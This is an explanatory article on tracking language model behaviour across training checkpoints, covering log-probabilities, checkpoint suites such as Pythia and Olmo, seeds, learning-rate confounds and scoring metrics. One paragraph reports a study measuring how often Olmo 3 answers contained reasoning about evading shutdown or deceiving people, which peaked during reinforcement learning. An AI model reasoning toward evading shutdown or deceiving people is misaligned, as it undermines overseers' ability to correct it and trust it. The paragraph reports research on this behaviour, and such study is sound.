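# Tracking language model behaviour across training checkpoints through outputs

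## Checkpoints, training stages and output-level measures

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Its predictions depend on its weights, billions of numbers that start out random and that training adjusts gradually over days or months. A copy of the weights saved during training, called a checkpoint, can be run like a finished model, though it is usually less capable. With enough checkpoints, researchers can trace how a behaviour developed. Some study the weights or the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the network computes while it processes a text. In output-level analysis, researchers give every checkpoint the same prompts and compare the texts each one produces or the probabilities it assigns to possible continuations.

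### Steps, tokens and checkpoints

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, fragments of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. In each training step, the model makes predictions on a batch of text, and a procedure called the optimiser shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made those predictions better. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. For the 7-billion-weight version, the paper reports batches of about 4 million tokens and 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining, which comes to roughly 1.5 million steps.

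A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's weights at one point in training. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026), a study of how grammatical knowledge develops over training, writes θ<sub>t</sub> for all the parameters after t optimiser updates. Nobody keeps a checkpoint from every update, because the files would take up too much storage. At two bytes per weight, one copy of a 7-billion-weight model takes up 14 gigabytes, and a copy for every step of Olmo 3's pretraining would take up about 20 petabytes. The grammar study's checkpoints come from steps 100, 350, 1,250 and so on, up to 30,800. They are closer together at the start because behaviour changes fastest there.

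Some released checkpoints do not fit the definition. Developers sometimes average the weights of several copies because the average scores better, and the Olmo team made its 32-billion-weight base model by merging the last three checkpoints of one training stage. A merged model runs normally, but no optimiser step produced it, so its place on the run's timeline is set by convention.

Each training run also depends on chance, because the initial weights and the order of the training data are random. A seed is the number that fixes these choices, so the same recipe with a different seed yields a different model. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that researchers who study a phenomenon across seeds are choosing, often without noticing, to treat whatever is peculiar to one seed as noise to average away. Researchers with only a single run cannot tell which results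 are peculiar to its seed and which are general.

### The stages of a run

Developers train a modern model in stages, each with its own data and often its own objective. In pretraining, the first and by far the longest stage, the model learns to predict the next token of an enormous corpus, which for Olmo 3 included web pages, academic papers and code. Mid-training keeps that objective but uses a much smaller, more carefully selected corpus (100 billion tokens for Olmo 3, with a lot of mathematics, code and question answering). The Olmo team then added a stage on long documents. The result is a base model, which continues text and does little else. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave one such model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model completed the sentence with George W. Bush and continued with text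 about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through post-training, answered the same prompt in two sentences.

Post-training covers the later stages, which turn a base model into an assistant or a reasoning model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to predict example answers token by token. Olmo 3 Think, a reasoning model with 7 billion weights, was trained on about 2.3 million of these examples. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and adjusts the weights so that the better answer becomes more probable relative to the worse one. The Olmo team took the better answers from Qwen 3 32B, a model with 32 billion weights, and the worse ones from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B.

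Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced under that name, trains a model without example answers. The model writes its own answers, a program checks them (for example, by comparing a maths answer with a known solution or running code on test cases), and training raises the probability of answers that score above the average for their prompt. The name is sometimes used a little loosely, as in Olmo 3's RLVR stage, where the reward for open-ended chat came from a second language model's judgement instead of a verifiable check.

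A step number such as "step 200" is hard to interpret without knowing the training stage, because a step means something different in each stage. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think had gone through 750 reinforcement-learning steps at its first release, whereas its pretraining took nearly 700,000 steps.

### From a context to a log-probability

Whatever stage a checkpoint comes from, it does the same thing when it runs: it takes a context and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Trott, in *How a model got its weights*, uses the context "I like my coffee with cream and", after which a good model should give "sugar" a high probability. To generate text, software draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the context and runs the model again. Scoring an existing text involves no drawing. The software reads off the probability of each token given all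 the tokens before it, and multiplies. Since the product for a long text is vanishingly small, people take logarithms and add instead:

$$\log P(x_1,\dots,x_T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Take the text "cream and sugar" after the context "I like my coffee with", count each word as one token, and suppose that two checkpoints of the same run give these (invented) probabilities:

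| Token | Probability, early checkpoint | Log-probability | Probability, late checkpoint | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cream | 0.01 | −4.61 | 0.20 | −1.61 |
| and | 0.10 | −2.30 | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| sugar | 0.02 | −3.91 | 0.40 | −0.92 |
| whole text | 0.00002 | −10.82 | 0.04 | −3.22 |

The last row gives the natural log-probability of the text. Its negative is the surprisal, which is 10.82 at the early checkpoint and 3.22 at the late one. The text became about 2,000 times more probable, but the late checkpoint would still produce exactly these three words in only about one of every 25 attempts.

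The loss, which pretraining reduces, is the average surprisal per token over a large sample of text. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) tracked it for Pythia 160M, a small model with public checkpoints, and found that it fell from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000. This means the typical probability of the correct next token (the geometric mean) rose from about 2.4% to 6.9%. Over the same period, the model temporarily got worse at completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where "Mary" is right and "John" is wrong. The share of sentences in which it gave the right name the higher probability started near one half, the level expected from guessing, fell to 0.317, and later rose to nearly 1. The loss did not reflect this drop, presumably because such sentences make up a tiny share of ordinary text.

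### Levels of access

Whether an outsider can do such calculations depends on what the developer makes available. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) uses a scale of access taken from security testing. Black-box access means sending inputs and seeing outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inner workings, such as activations or sampling probabilities. White-box access covers the weights, the activations, the gradients (the directions of change that the optimiser uses) and the ability to fine-tune. The paper also includes outside-the-box access, which covers information about how the developer built and deployed the system.

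A simpler division is more useful for following a model over training. Output-level measures are computed only from the text a model produces or the probabilities it assigns to text, while internal measures are computed from weights, activations or gradients. Log-probabilities count as output-level here because they are the last thing the network computes before a token appears, and reading them requires no theory of what its layers do. Both the 2024 paper and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) instead classify them as grey-box access, along with activations. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) comes closer to the division used here, since it treats access to log-probabilities as separate from both seeing outputs and holding the weights.

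Having access to the probabilities, rather than only the text, still matters a good deal. At Pythia 160M's low point, the wrong name had a mean probability of 0.0238 and the right one 0.0118, a two-to-one ratio that is immediately visible from the probabilities. A researcher who could only sample would draw about 24 wrong names, 12 right ones and more than 960 other tokens in a thousand continuations.

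Sampling is nevertheless the fallback when a provider withholds log-probabilities, as *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) reported of Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude at the time. One draws the next token many times after the same context and estimates the probability of the token of interest as its share of the draws. This works for likely tokens, but a hundred draws from the early checkpoint in the coffee example would miss "cream" entirely more than a third of the time. The estimate would then be zero, which has no finite logarithm.

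All of this requires a checkpoint to query. Users of a commercial model can query only the version now on sale, and a checkpoint from the middle of its training is available only if someone saved it and either published it or agreed to run it for others. Developers who release weights often release only the final ones, but some, including the Olmo and Pythia teams, also release intermediate checkpoints. Researchers studying those models have the full weights, so they work from outputs alone by choice. The outputs are still not enough by themselves, because researchers need to know at which step the developer saved each checkpoint to put them in order.

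*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* recommends black-box tests partly because their results accurately reflect how a system would behave in practice. This reason applies poorly to a checkpoint from halfway through pretraining, since nobody uses it in practice. Its outputs are interesting mainly in comparison with those of earlier and later checkpoints.

### What the whole run adds

A measure's trajectory is the sequence of values it takes over successive checkpoints of one training run. It can show changes that a comparison of the first and last checkpoints misses. For example, a developer might measure how often a model answers a question with another question, and find that it does so in 10% of replies at the first checkpoint, 25%, 40% and 22% at the next three, and 10% again at the last. The first and last values are the same, but training instilled a habit and then removed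 it, and both developments need explaining. A developer who had stopped training halfway would have released a model that did this in 40% of replies.

A model's benchmark score can rise during training and then fall back to its earlier value. On AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares chat answers with those of a reference model, Ettinger and colleagues report that the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think scored 69.1 after SFT, 78.6 after DPO, 74.2 after 750 steps of RLVR and 69.1 after 2,300 steps. Repeated tests of the same model had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, so sampling noise is very unlikely to explain the 9.5-point rise after DPO.

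In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tracked how often the 7-billion-weight version's answers to 76 fixed prompts contained reasoning associated with behaviours such as evading shutdown or deceiving people. The rate was 25.0% after SFT, 46.1% at RLVR step 200 and 11.8% at the end. With so few prompts, the margins of error are wide (34% to 58% at the peak). Comparing only the endpoints would correctly show a decline but miss that the rate nearly doubled first.

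For a decision about release, it seems right to test only the final model, because that is the one people use. Biderman and colleagues argue that tracking a model across checkpoints also lets developers step in during training, for example by changing the data before the model has memorised sensitive text. They cite earlier work in which intermediate checkpoints predicted a model's final memorisation better than smaller, fully trained models did. This matters to whoever runs the training. An outsider who receives the checkpoints a year later can no longer step in, but can use them to help explain the model's behaviour.

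Researchers use a trajectory to learn whether a behaviour changed, when it changed and in what order behaviours appeared. Scores fluctuate between neighbouring checkpoints even when nothing lasting has happened, which makes it harder to tell whether a behaviour changed. The spacing of the saved checkpoints limits how precisely a change can be dated. In the grammar study, for example, a change between steps 350 and 1,250 can't be dated more exactly. Trott emphasises order. If behaviour A appears before behaviour B in run after run, B is unlikely to be the cause of A. But A doesn't necessarily cause B, since B may just need more text to learn from.

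Biderman and colleagues would like researchers to spend less effort on why a finished model gave a certain answer and more on why it developed the behaviour behind that answer. Outputs from successive checkpoints narrow the search by showing which stretch of training to examine. To explain the behaviour, researchers also need to know what the training data contained or, better, have a second run on altered data.

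## Choosing the run and the checkpoints

The runs best suited to checkpoint analysis come with published checkpoints, the training data and repeats with other seeds. Most of these runs train small models. Larger open models are usually released with only one seed, and closed models usually have no published checkpoints.

### The released runs

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) introduced a family of models designed for this kind of research. The models came in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion weights (two smaller ones were added later), and all were trained on the same text in the same order. The text came from the Pile, an English collection of about 300 billion tokens. The team also released its data loader, so researchers can look up the passages a model was trained on at any given step. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine seeds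 at each of five sizes. In these 45 runs, a new seed changes both the initial weights and the data order, so a difference between two runs can't be attributed to either factor alone.

The Open-GPT2 runs are ten models with the GPT-2 architecture that a Stanford project trained on OpenWebText, a public corpus. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) used the same corpus for the Parc models in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*. These models use either the standard transformer architecture or one of two alternatives, Mamba and RWKV. Parc models with the same seed were trained on the same sequences at the same steps, which makes the architectures easy to compare, and their phases of behaviour turned out to be much alike. OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), are far larger, and their training includes stages after pretraining.

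| Suite | Sizes (weights) | Text per run | Checkpoints per run | Seeds per size | Stages with checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 14M to 12B | The Pile, 300 billion tokens | 154: step 0, steps 1, 2, 4 up to 512, then every 1,000 | 1 | Pretraining |
| PolyPythias | 14M to 410M | As Pythia, in a new order | 154, as Pythia | 9 more | Pretraining |
| Open-GPT2 | 124M, 355M | OpenWebText, about 210 billion tokens | About 600, including steps 10, 20, 40 and 80 | 5 | Pretraining |
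| Parc | 130M to 169M | OpenWebText, about 2 billion tokens | 73 over 4,000 steps | 6 per architecture | Pretraining |
| OLMo 2 | 1B, 7B, 13B, 32B | Mostly web text, 3.9 trillion tokens in the 7B model's first stage | About every 1,000 steps | 1 | Pretraining, mid-training |
| Olmo 3 | 7B, 32B | Web, papers and code, 5.9 trillion (7B) or 5.5 trillion (32B) tokens in pretraining | Many in each stage, but none near the first 100 million tokens | 1 | Pretraining to RLVR |

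Ettinger and colleagues also count Marin (from Stanford), Apertus and K2-V2 as fully open, and the last two include models with 70 billion weights. Work from 2026 still relies heavily on Pythia, whose early checkpoints are hard to replace. But Pythia models were trained on 300 billion tokens, too few to make them a good guide to what current models can do.

A published list of checkpoints needs checking before anyone plans a study around it. Michaelov and colleagues left out one of the five larger Open-GPT2 seeds because of a known fault, and they traced an odd spread late in training to another seed's checkpoint at step 256,000. Neelectric, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, found that seven of the expected OLMo 2 7B checkpoints were missing, including step 100,000. Training can also split into branches, as it did for Olmo 3 32B, whose developers ran two mid-training branches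 in parallel and merged them.

Researchers can recreate missing checkpoints if the recipe and data are public. Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training* describes a repeat of that model's first 37,000 steps, from the official starting weights, with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. The repeat isn't identical to the original, because large training jobs are not perfectly reproducible, but the two can be compared at the steps they share. People outside Ai2 have done the same for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). cbai-eval-awareness' *OLMo-3-32B SFT* covers the first 100 steps at intervals of 25, and *OLMo-3-7B-Think-SFT Training Checkpoints* offers 20 checkpoints from a repeat of the smaller model's SFT, spaced more closely at the start.

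### Closed models

For a closed model, outsiders lack the intermediate checkpoints, the training data and its order, the learning-rate schedule and usually the number of training steps. They can query a series of releases through the provider's API, but those releases, ordered by date, do not necessarily form a training trajectory.

OLMo 2 7B and Olmo 3 7B show the problem with treating successive releases as checkpoints of one run. Ai2 released them in succession at about the same size, but trained them separately on different text and gave the newer one an extra stage on long documents. A difference between them could come from any of these changes. Olmo 3's training did not continue from OLMo 2's in the way that step 2,000 of a run continues from step 1,000.

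Successive releases sometimes belong to one run. Outsiders know that Olmo 3.1 Think 32B came from further reinforcement learning on Olmo 3 Think 32B because the developers said so. Users of a closed API generally can't tell whether two releases come from the same run, but they can still compare them to find out whether the newer one behaves differently, which is often what they need to know.

### Spacing the checkpoints

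Pythia's early checkpoints are spaced logarithmically, each at double the step number of the one before, and from step 1,000 onwards they are evenly spaced. Even spacing lets you locate a change to within the same number of steps anywhere in the run. With doubling, the interval between checkpoints grows with the step number, so a change near step 30 can be placed within 16 steps, but one near step 60,000 could only be placed within about 33,000.

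Evenly spaced checkpoints can miss changes early in training, such as one reported in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave Pythia models openings such as "I love" and compared the probability of a correctly inflected continuation ("books.") with that of an incorrect one ("book."). The probability of the correct forms began to climb by about 100 million tokens at the latest. At Pythia's 2.1 million tokens per step, that is around step 48, between the checkpoints at steps 32 and 64. With one checkpoint every 1,000 steps, the first after step 0 would come at 2.1 billion tokens, about twenty times as many. The researchers had this problem with Olmo 3, where they could see the later phases but not the onset. If the onset came after the same amount of text there, it would fall at about step 25.

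Checkpoints spaced by doubling are too far apart late in training to date a change precisely. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that after step 65,000, accuracy in the larger Pythia models began to correlate with how often the relevant terms occur in the training text. A researcher who kept doubling the step number would have checkpoints at steps 64,000 and 128,000, and could say only that the change happened between 45% and 90% of the way through the run.

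Pythia's early checkpoints can be too far apart as well. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) located a reorganisation of the network's final layer between steps 512 and about 1,600. The only checkpoint released between those steps is step 1,000.

Skipping saved checkpoints makes it harder to tell when a behaviour changed, just as it does when the developer never saved them. To limit costs, van der Wal and colleagues ran their benchmarks on 27 of the 154 checkpoints: everything up to step 1,000, then steps 3,000, 13,000, 23,000 and so on. When they report that a behavioural measure levelled off "around step 10<sup>4</sup>", the benchmark data show only that this happened between steps 3,000 and 13,000.

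A sensible approach is to first test checkpoints spaced roughly logarithmically, plus some evenly spaced ones in the second half of training, and then test more checkpoints where the curve bends. This finds most lasting changes without testing many checkpoints, but it can miss a brief dip that starts and ends between two of the checkpoints tested first.

### Steps or tokens

If the batch size stays constant during a run, steps and tokens are proportional, so the choice of axis changes only the labels. The choice matters when comparing runs, because a Pythia step covers about 2.1 million tokens and an Open-GPT2 or Parc step about 0.5 million. At step 1,000, a Pythia model has trained on about four times as much text as an Open-GPT2 or Parc model.

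It is safest to report both steps and tokens, because counting tokens doesn't remove the differences between runs. Tokens measure how much text a model has read. If that amount determined when behaviour changes, the OpenWebText models should need about four times as many steps as Pythia to reach the same phase, but Michaelov and colleagues found that they generally needed fewer. This doesn't show that steps are the right axis, since the runs also differ in data and training settings.

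Token counts also don't show whether the training data was repeated. The Pythia team trained a second copy of each model on a version of the Pile without near-duplicates, which holds only 207 billion tokens. These models trained on 300 billion tokens, so they went through the text about one and a half times and began the second pass at roughly step 99,000.

The token counts in checkpoint labels can mislead. *GGUFs of stage1-step928646-tokens3896B, the final pretrain step of OLMo-2-1124-7B*, deltanym's compressed copy of one checkpoint, keeps the official label in its title, which gives 3,896 billion tokens at step 928,646, or about 4.2 million tokens per step. At that rate, step 1,000 should come at 4.2 billion tokens, but Ai2 labels it 5 billion, apparently because the labels round up. This 19% error is visible on a logarithmic plot, so it is better to compute token counts from the step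 number and the batch size.

Some papers report when a change happens as a fraction of training completed. He and colleagues place the reorganisation they describe at 0.4–1.1% of Pythia's pretraining. This is convenient for describing one run, but the fraction depends on how long the developer planned to train. A change at step 1,000 comes at 0.7% of Pythia's run and at 25% of a Parc run.

### Seeds and outlier runs

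The PolyPythias runs show how risky it is to study only one seed. Van der Wal and colleagues tested the models on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. Models of every size scored near chance on four of them, so those four can't show whether performance is stable across seeds. On the other four, accuracy was mostly consistent across seeds of the same size and rose at about the same point in training.

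Agreement on individual questions was much weaker. The team measured it with Cohen's κ, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p<sub>o</sub> is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer, and p<sub>e</sub> is the share expected by chance. The other seeds' κ with seed 0 peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000 and then settled at about 0.5. With four equally common answer options, a κ of 0.5 means that two models choose the same option on about 62% of questions. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the models all began with the same wrong default answer, so the early peak probably doesn't mean that they had learned the same thing.

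Results from one seed are therefore a reasonable guide to other seeds' benchmark averages, but not to their answers to particular questions. A study of when a model learns one fact needs several seeds, or many facts of the same kind.

Two of the 50 runs were outliers, both at 410 million weights (seeds 3 and 4). The team standardised the final accuracies across the seeds of each size and flagged runs more than two standard deviations from the mean. The same two runs had sudden spikes in training loss and sharp drops in accuracy. The loss spikes are more convincing evidence than the two-standard-deviation rule, because with only ten runs, bad ones inflate the standard deviation and can go unflagged. If two of the ten were equally bad and the other eight identical, the bad ones would lie exactly two standard deviations below the mean, and the rule would miss them.

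The outliers differed from the other runs in statistics computed from their weights long before their scores fell. This gave little practical warning, though, because the team needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict final performance reliably.

The number of seeds needed depends on the measure. Michaelov and colleagues found almost no difference between seeds in correlations computed over about 78,000 words, so two or three seeds would have shown the same pattern. Scores on the gender-bias benchmarks in PolyPythias varied a lot between seeds, which van der Wal and colleagues attribute mainly to unreliable tests. More seeds would average out some of that variation but wouldn't make the tests valid.

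Five seeds seem a fair default. Someone who picks one of the ten 410M runs at random has a 20% chance of studying an outlier without knowing it. Someone who picks five at random has a 78% chance of including at least one outlier, along with normal runs to compare it with. Five is still too few to estimate how common outliers are.

Many seeds are available only for small models, which behave differently from larger ones in some ways. In PolyPythias, accuracy fell between steps 10,000 and 100,000 at every size except 410M, and it fell most in the smallest models. A researcher who saw that decline in all ten seeds of a 14M model would have a well-replicated result, but it wouldn't hold for the 410M model.

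### The learning-rate confound

The learning rate sets how far the optimiser moves the weights in each step. Developers usually raise it from near zero over a short warm-up and then lower it gradually. Pythia follows a cosine schedule, in which the rate t steps into a decay lasting T steps is

$$\eta_t = \eta_{\min} + \tfrac{1}{2}(\eta_{\max} - \eta_{\min})\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right)$$

Halfway through the decay, the learning rate is midway between its highest and lowest values. Each batch pulls the weights in a slightly different direction, so at a high rate they keep jumping about. As the rate falls, the jumps shrink, the weights settle and the loss drops further. A checkpoint from the middle of Pythia's run has been trained on 150 billion tokens, but it would probably score worse than a model whose developer scheduled the decay to finish at 150 billion tokens.

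An improvement late in a run may therefore come from the falling learning rate instead of the additional text. The falling rate may also explain why behaviour grows steadier, since smaller steps would make checkpoints increasingly alike towards the end of a run in any case. Van der Wal and colleagues measured how far the models' internal representations turned between checkpoints. They found that the movement peaked around step 2,000, near the end of the warm-up, and then declined roughly in line with the learning rate.

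The learning rate can also change when a behaviour appears. He et al. trained small models from the same initial weights on the same data, varying only the learning rate of the readout, the matrix that turns the network's last internal state into scores for each token. With a higher rate, the outputs sooner reflected information that the internal states already contained, while the final loss barely changed. They trained each model only once, with 31 million weights, so the size of the effect in larger models is unknown. Still, the result makes a difference of a few hundred steps between two training recipes hard to interpret. This problem affects any comparison across Pythia sizes, because the 70M model's highest learning rate was about eight times that of the 12B model.

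Changes in behaviour are harder to explain at stage boundaries, because developers often change the data and the learning rate together. For its mid-training stage, OLMo 2 switches from mostly web text to a smaller, more targeted collection, and the learning rate commonly falls close to zero in stages of this kind. If mathematics scores jump at that point, the new mathematics text could be the cause, but so could the lower learning rate, which might have raised scores even on the old data.

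The most direct remedy is to continue training each checkpoint briefly on the same kind of data while lowering the learning rate to near zero, then test the resulting model instead of the original. All the points on the curve then represent finished models. Restarting cleanly requires the optimiser's saved state, which developers don't always publish. The extra training is negligible at step 100,000 but would outweigh whatever the model had learned by step 64. For very early checkpoints, it makes more sense to accept the confound and compare runs that share a learning-rate schedule.

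Finishing checkpoints is practical only for small models. Finishing thirty Pythia checkpoints with 7,150 extra steps each (5% of the original run) would take 214,500 steps, one and a half times the original training. Olmo 3 32B's pretraining, mid-training and long-context stages took about 47 days on up to 1,024 processors, so an outsider might manage to finish a handful of its checkpoints. Averaging the weights of neighbouring checkpoints approximates some of the effect of finishing without any training.

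When a new training stage changes both the data and the learning rate, researchers can separate the two effects by training four short continuations from the last checkpoint of the old stage: old data at the old rate, old data at a falling rate, new data at the old rate, and new data at a falling rate. Researchers who can't train models should at least plot the learning rate beneath the behaviour. If both curves bend at the same step, the change in behaviour may have little to do with the data.

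### What it costs

Suppose a researcher tests 30 checkpoints from each of 5 seeds on 1,000 items:

$$30 \times 5 \times 1{,}000 = 150{,}000 \text{ item evaluations}$$

Scoring 1,000 texts of 100 tokens each at 150 checkpoints means processing 15 million tokens. A model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so Pythia 410M needs about 1.2 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations, which take some 20 minutes on a processor that sustains 10 trillion per second. Multiple-choice items with four answers take up to four times as long, because the model has to score each answer separately. The 150 checkpoints occupy about 123 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and downloading and loading them may well take longer than the scoring.

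At 8,000 tokens per generated answer, which is plausible for a reasoning model, 150,000 evaluations produce 1.2 billion tokens. A processor that generates 2,000 tokens per second would need about a week, and a judge model would then have to process the answers.

The number of evaluations is the product of the numbers of items, checkpoints and seeds, so for a fixed total, more of one means less of another. More items reduce the sampling error of each point. With 1,000 items and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points. More checkpoints help to date a change, and more seeds show whether it recurs. Most of the full grid covers stretches where little happens, so it is usually more efficient to evaluate all 30 checkpoints of one seed, find the change, and test the other four seeds at the ten checkpoints around it. That takes 70,000 evaluations instead of 150,000. The ten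 checkpoints would miss a change that happens at a very different time in another seed, so a flat curve in one of the four seeds is a reason to test the rest of that run.

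## Choosing what to measure in the outputs

The same checkpoints can give a smooth curve, a sudden jump or a flat line, depending on how a researcher scores their outputs. Scores based on probabilities work from the first step of training but can be hard to relate to anything a user would notice. Scores of generated text are closer to practical use, but they are uninformative until a checkpoint can write a recognisable answer.

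### Log-probabilities of fixed texts

The simplest measure is the log-probability that each checkpoint assigns to a text chosen in advance. It requires access to token probabilities, but the model doesn't need to be able to follow instructions, so the measure works even at step 0.

The text being scored has to include enough to rule out unintended continuations. When Shirin Abkenar and colleagues compared continuations such as "books" and "book" after "I love", they ended each one with a full stop. Without the full stop, the probability of "book" would also include grammatical phrases like "I love book clubs", and the comparison would no longer test the inflection.

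The log-probability of right answers can rise without a model getting better at telling them from wrong ones. The same team asked models to pick the three most different words from a list of ten. Early checkpoints can hardly follow such a request, so the researchers computed the probability of each of the 120 possible triplets instead of having the models generate answers. The most divergent triplets became much more probable over training, but so did the rest. The ten most divergent held just under a tenth of the total probability at both the start and end of training, close to the 8% they would hold if all triplets were equally likely. The models had mostly learned to repeat words from the list. A researcher who plotted only the probability of the best answers would have seen steady progress on a task where the models barely improved.

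### Minimal pairs

Comparing each text with a wrong alternative avoids this problem. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one respect, and only one of them is acceptable. The model passes if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. *BLiMP* (2019) introduced the standard English collection, which has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, each set testing one contrast. For example, one pair is "Galileo had talked to Bell" and "This car had talked to Bell".

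Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues (2021), in *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models*, used these pairs to test whether different models learn grammar in the same order. They trained four small GPT-2 models with different seeds, one larger GPT-2, and models with a different architecture (Transformer-XL). They represented each checkpoint as a list of its 67 accuracies and correlated these lists between models. A high correlation means that two models are relatively accurate on the same contrasts, even if one scores better overall.

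The correlation between seeds was already very high after 10,000 steps, when the models were still poor at predicting text. Larger and smaller models learn at different speeds, so the team compared them at equal perplexity (the exponential of the average surprisal) instead of equal steps, and found correlations above 0.9. Changing the training corpus altered the order more than changing the seed did, though this effect shrank during training. Two models were usually most alike when their average accuracies were about equal, so a model's overall score largely predicts which contrasts it has mastered. The pattern did not hold for 5-gram models, which predict a word from counts of the four words before it, so the order can't be explained simply by some pairs being easier for any model.

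The two sizes of GPT-2 also agreed on individual minimal pairs, with a κ of 0.83. Van der Wal and colleagues found only about 0.5 between Pythia seeds on multiple-choice questions. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but results on individual minimal pairs seem more likely to carry over to another model than results on individual hard exam questions.

A model can score highly on some sets of minimal pairs using word frequency alone. Choshen and colleagues also tested a unigram model, which scores sentences by how common their words are and ignores context. It got every pair right in seven of the 67 sets, scored 98.1% on an eighth, and got every pair wrong in eight others. The smallest GPT-2 did well from the start on six of the eight sets that the unigram model did well on. On three of the sets that the unigram model got entirely wrong, GPT-2 started at 0% and later improved.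 Because 0% is far below chance, these early checkpoints must have consistently preferred the wrong sentence, presumably because it contained the more common word.

Accuracy can also fall as a model gets better at language. In one set of pairs, always preferring "she" or "he" to "herself" or "himself" gives a perfect score. Early checkpoints behave much like n-gram models and do well on some such sets, then get worse as they start to use more of the sentence. Someone who saw only the falling curve might conclude that the model was getting worse at grammar, when it was probably relying less on a shortcut. It is worth running a unigram and a bigram model on any set of pairs before using it to track checkpoints.

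BLiMP's sentences come from templates, and *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises them for low structural diversity and implausible meanings. A thousand pairs from one template are also a much weaker test than a thousand unrelated sentences, because a single shortcut can solve them all.

Minimal pairs can test more than grammar. In *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025) paired children's real replies to a caregiver with random replies from other conversations. They matched the two replies in length, because longer texts tend to have lower probabilities, and left out replies that repeated the caregiver's words, because a model could favour those by copying. Their small model chose the real reply in 64.3% of the pairs matched by word count, and in 68.4% after DPO on pairs of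 the same kind. Its BLiMP score stayed at about 56%, so a researcher tracking only BLiMP would have missed the change.

### Multiple-choice accuracy

Researchers can score a multiple-choice question by listing the options in the prompt and comparing the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D, or by leaving out the letters and comparing the probabilities of the full answers. Scoring by letter requires the separate skill of matching each letter to its option. A checkpoint that has learned the answers but always gives "A" the highest probability will score about 25% if the correct answers are spread evenly across the letters.

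Scoring the full text of each answer removes the need for option letters, but the score then depends on the answer's length. Suppose the correct answer has six tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, and a wrong answer has two tokens, each with a probability of 0.2. Their total log-probabilities are −4.16 and −3.22, so the wrong answer scores higher. Dividing by the number of tokens gives −0.69 and −1.61, which ranks the correct answer first. This isn't always fairer, because it favours long answers with predictable endings, such as "United States of America". If the two rules give trajectories of different shapes, it is best to report both.

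### Generated text

When a provider releases only text, researchers have to score what the model writes. A rule can check whether an answer matches a reference, extract the final number from a calculation, or run code on test cases. Rules take little compute and give the same output the same score every time, but they reject correct answers written in an unexpected form and can't assess qualities such as politeness.

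Researchers often use a judge model to rate qualities such as contextual fit and fluency. Padovani and colleagues had one rate a child's reply on both from 0 to 5 and told it to give low ratings to replies that were too short. With an instruction like this, a model can appear to improve over training just because its replies get longer. They tried several judges and chose a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model because it kept to the requested output format, which made the ratings easy to collect but didn't make them accurate. When the team trained its own model to earn higher ratings, accuracy on the word-matched dialogue pairs fell from 64.3% to 60.6%. The training method may have caused some of the drop, but higher ratings didn't guarantee a better grasp of dialogue.

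Generated text is least useful at the start of training. Choshen and colleagues note that models at this stage often repeat a single word, such as "the", even though minimal-pair tests already show that they have learned some grammar.

### How a metric can create a jump

Suppose a task has a ten-token answer, and a rule marks it correct only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent, the chance of a correct answer is p<sup>10</sup>:

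| Accuracy per token | Expected wrong tokens out of ten | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.70 | 3 | 0.03 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.98 | 0.2 | 0.82 |

When answers are ten tokens long and scored by exact match, raising per-token accuracy from 0.50 to 0.70 raises the score by less than 3 percentage points, whereas going from 0.90 to 0.98 raises it by 47. A model whose per-token accuracy improves steadily would therefore appear to learn nothing for a long time and then learn the task quickly. Longer answers make the curve steeper. Small tests exaggerate the effect, because with 100 questions a checkpoint at 0.50 per token has about a 91% chance of scoring exactly zero. These figures are only a rough guide, because errors aren't independent in practice.

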